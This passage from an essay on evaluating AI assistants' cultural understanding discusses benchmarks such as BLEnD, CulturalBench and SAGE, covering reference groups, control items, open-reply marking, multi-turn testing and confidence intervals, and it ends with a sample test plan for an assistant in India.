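A larger group helps only if it includes the right people. BLEnD's groups of five sometimes came from one locality, and many of the language experts who helped build it were academics with good English. When CulturalBench's British checkers couldn't answer questions about Welsh customs, the researchers sent those questions to people in Wales. An assistant's reference group should come from its expected users, including those who are hard to recruit online. Having an outsider read the draft questions also helps, because insiders may not notice an ambiguity, as Steffensen found with "the marriage was arranged".

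Questions on which the group disagrees are worth keeping in a separate set. If half of the local people take "I'll try" as a refusal and half don't, a good assistant should ask which is meant or allow for both readings. A test with only questions the group agrees on can't show whether an assistant does this.

### Recognising what someone means

A system that treats every "I'll try" as a refusal will pass a test that contains only refusals. To catch this, the tester needs control items in which the literal reading is right, as TaarofBench has. One such item could be a message from a friend who probably means to come: "Let's see, I'll try. My shift ends at seven, so keep me a plate." If a test has 80 refusals and 20 sincere promises, a system that always predicts a refusal scores 80 per cent overall. Scoring the two groups separately reveals the problem, because the system gets 100 per cent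 on the refusals and 0 on the promises.

Another control removes the conversation, as Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues did with "some", and sets aside the items that the system still gets right.

*Do Large Language Models Truly Understand Cross-cultural Differences?* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, December 2025) introduces SAGE, a benchmark that tests whether a model can carry a concept from one culture to another. The researchers chose 210 concepts with four experts and wrote 4,530 questions in Chinese and Spanish. Some concepts have a clear equivalent in the other language. Others overlap only partly, such as the Chinese "guójiā", which can be "nación" or "estado" in Spanish depending on whether the speaker means the nation or the state. Some have no real counterpart, such as "yuan", roughly a destined tie between people, which isn't the same as the Spanish "destino".

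The questions don't name the concepts they test. For example, a model reads about an exchange of stories about China's Mid-Autumn Festival and Mexico's Day of the Dead, and has to work out why people interpret a symbol differently. Nearly two-thirds of the questions are multiple choice, and some wrong options express common mistakes, such as assuming that a symbol means the same thing everywhere.

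GPT-4o scored 41 per cent in Chinese and 40 per cent in Spanish. When the prompt explained the concept and how the cultures differed, its scores rose by 46 to 50 points. Guo and colleagues conclude that models often have the relevant knowledge but fail to retrieve and apply it. Their conclusion fits what happened with *malu* and taarof, but the experiment can't establish it, because the prompt supplied the knowledge the models were supposed to have already. A better test would ask each model to explain the concept in its own words, then include that explanation with the question.

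SAGE's lowest scores are also hard to interpret. The weakest model got 4 per cent in Chinese. A fifth of the questions are true or false, so guessing on those alone should give about 10 per cent. The researchers counted missing replies as wrong, so the model may often have failed to answer. The benchmark's distinction between full, partial and missing equivalents is useful, and testers can reuse it, but its scores are weaker evidence of how well models understand other cultures.

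### Using context in an open reply

CulturalBench's multiple-choice version gives a model four possible answers to each question, which users don't do when they ask an assistant something. OpenAI's o1 scored 89.6 per cent on this version, close to the human score of 92.4. When Chiu and colleagues turned each question into four true-or-false questions and gave credit only if the model got all four right, o1's score fell to 61.4 per cent. They also found a shortcut in the multiple-choice version. Choosing the option whose embedding was most similar to that of the country's name, without using the question, scored 40 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

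Much of o1's drop could come from the stricter scoring. A system that judges each option correctly 88.5 per cent of the time, with independent mistakes, gets all four right in 0.885⁴ = 61 per cent of cases. A more revealing result is that models averaged 50 per cent on questions with one right answer and 21 per cent on questions with more than one, while the difference for people was only 6 points. For example, chopsticks and spoons are both correct answers to the question of which utensils Chinese people usually use.

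Free replies remove the shortcut but are harder to mark. Ousidhoum and colleagues counted an answer as right only if its words matched a local person's answer, after allowing for differences such as accents and word endings. They rejected looser comparisons of meaning because a croissant and cake or bread are similar answers to a question about breakfast, but only one may be right for a given country. Matching words this way may mark a correct answer wrong if it is phrased unexpectedly.

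In BLEnD, models' average scores on English short-answer and multiple-choice questions had a correlation of 0.98 across countries. Multiple choice is therefore an easy way to find the countries where models are weak, but a poor way to predict how often an assistant's own replies will be right.

Open replies are easiest to mark when they have a checkable result, such as a number of chairs, a date or an amount in rupees. People from the reference group should mark replies that give advice or draft a letter. An AI judge can do some of the marking once the tester has compared its marks with the group's on a sample.

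A test question can also leave out context that the reply depends on. Branco and colleagues object that cultural tests usually name the country, as in "What is the most popular indoor sport in Spain?", although people don't write "in Spain" when they talk to a chatbot. The criticism is fair, because a model that is told the country doesn't have to infer it. They prefer to leave the country out and see what the model answers. If the model describes a nuclear family as two parents and their children in one household, they take that as a sign that the model is not aligned with Chinese culture.

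That conclusion is too strong when nothing in the question points to China. A system's default reading is useful to know, but no single answer could suit every possible user. A fairer test replaces the country's name with evidence that a real conversation would contain, as CAPRI does with names and phone numbers.

The people who mark the replies need context too. Suppose a test question is "How much should I tip?", and one system recommends about 20 per cent while another says that tipping isn't customary. Markers in Chicago would probably prefer the first answer, and markers in Tokyo the second, so the systems' ranking could depend on whom the tester hired. To prevent this, the tester should give the markers a written note of who is asking and where. Whether the system also receives the note depends on the purpose of the test. If it doesn't, a good reply might ask where the user is or state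 which place it assumes.

### Getting through a whole conversation

*Computational Hermeneutics* (Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should treat meaning as dependent on context. Hermeneutics is the theory and practice of interpretation, and scholars use it to judge how good a reading of a novel or historical event is. The paper holds that an AI system faces the same three difficulties as any interpreter: meaning emerges only in context, several interpretations can be valid at once, and interpretations can conflict without one prevailing.

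They recommend tests that run over several exchanges, include people, and measure the cultural setting as well as the model's output. To support using several exchanges, they cite research on replies that seem social, such as validating a user's emotions to build a relationship. People came to see the model as social only after several turns, so a single-question test would miss the effect.

The proposal isn't a usable test by itself, because it has no items, scoring rule or results. It also denies that any comprehensive set of tasks could measure cultural output. Most of its examples are works such as poems and paintings, which nobody has to reduce to one meaning. But a user who types "03/04" normally has one date in mind and can tell the tester afterwards which one. Accepting several interpretations of such a request would mean marking plain mistakes as correct.

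A tester can put the same words into two settings that need different replies, and give credit only if the system gets both right. For example, "Be my guest" could come from an Iranian taxi driver at the end of a ride, or from a hotel receptionist pointing at the free coffee. A system that ignores the setting will get at least one wrong. For a letter of condolence, where several replies may be suitable, the tester can report what share of the reference group would be willing to send the system's letter.

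To test a whole conversation, the tester gives people a goal without a script. Each participant writes down what she wants before she starts, and the tester compares this with the result. The tester should also count her corrections and restarts, which "Navigating Rifts" used as signs of trouble, as well as the system's needless questions and any mistakes she didn't notice. Counting unnoticed mistakes matters most for reminders and payments, because a satisfied user may not yet know that the date is wrong.

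Simulated users cost less than human testers but tend to reveal facts more neatly. A simulated user built on the same model as the assistant may also share its assumptions. If both read "03/04" as 4 March, the conversation looks like a success, even though a real user might have meant 3 April. Simulated users are useful for finding faults early, but the final judgement should rest on tests with people.

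### How much a score can show

A test uses a sample of the requests that a system might receive, so its score is uncertain. For a score p on n independent questions, an approximate 95 per cent interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a system scores 80 per cent on 100 questions, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 72 to 88 per cent. On 1,000 questions, the same score gives an interval of about 77.5 to 82.5 per cent.

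GPT-5 scored highest in *CulturalMenuBench* at 57.1 per cent, followed by Claude 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 at 56.1 per cent each. The test appears to have 378 questions, based on the reported error counts, so each score has a margin of error of about 5 points either way. The one-point difference, which amounts to four questions, is too small to be a reason to prefer GPT-5.

When two systems answer the same questions, only the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better. Suppose one system scores 80 and another 86 on 100 questions, and they differ on just ten, with the second right on eight of those and the first on two. Two equally good systems would split ten such questions at least that unevenly about 11 per cent of the time.

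The formula assumes that each question adds new evidence. Three versions of one scenario, with only the names and places changed, add less evidence than three separate scenarios, so the interval should be wider than the formula gives. Running the same question ten times shows how consistent a system is but doesn't make the sample of questions larger. The interval also doesn't account for a badly chosen reference group, since a thousand questions marked by the wrong people give a precise but misleading score.

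### A test plan for one assistant in India

Suppose a company wants to offer an assistant in India that handles invitations, reminders and bookings in English and in Hindi typed in Latin letters. It could test the assistant as follows:

1. Before testing, decide which mistakes would delay the launch and what scores are good enough. A wrong payment should count for more than a stiff phrase.
2. Collect real requests from people who agree to share them, and record what each person meant. Keep the test private so that no developer can train a model on it.
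3. Recruit a reference group of 20 likely users from different regions, age groups and sizes of town. Treat an answer as settled if at least 16 of them agree. For other items, accept a reply that asks or covers the main readings.
4. Write 200 pairs of items that use the same words in two settings, including dates, prices, polite refusals and sincere promises. Give credit only when both replies are right. A score of 80 per cent would have an interval of about 5.5 points either way.
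5. Ask 100 other people to complete one task each with the assistant, and a similar group to do the same tasks with a human helper. Compare the results, corrections, needless questions and unnoticed mistakes. With groups of this size, only large differences will mean much.
6. Test costly actions separately. If the assistant makes no serious mistake in 300 varied requests to pay or send something, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate for such requests is below 1 per cent.
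7. After each failure, present the same point as a multiple-choice question and then as a factual one. If the assistant doesn't know that "dekhte hain" can be a refusal, it needs examples or reference material. If it knows but still counts the guest, try changing its instructions first.
8. Repeat the tests with some new items whenever the model, its instructions or its memory system changes.
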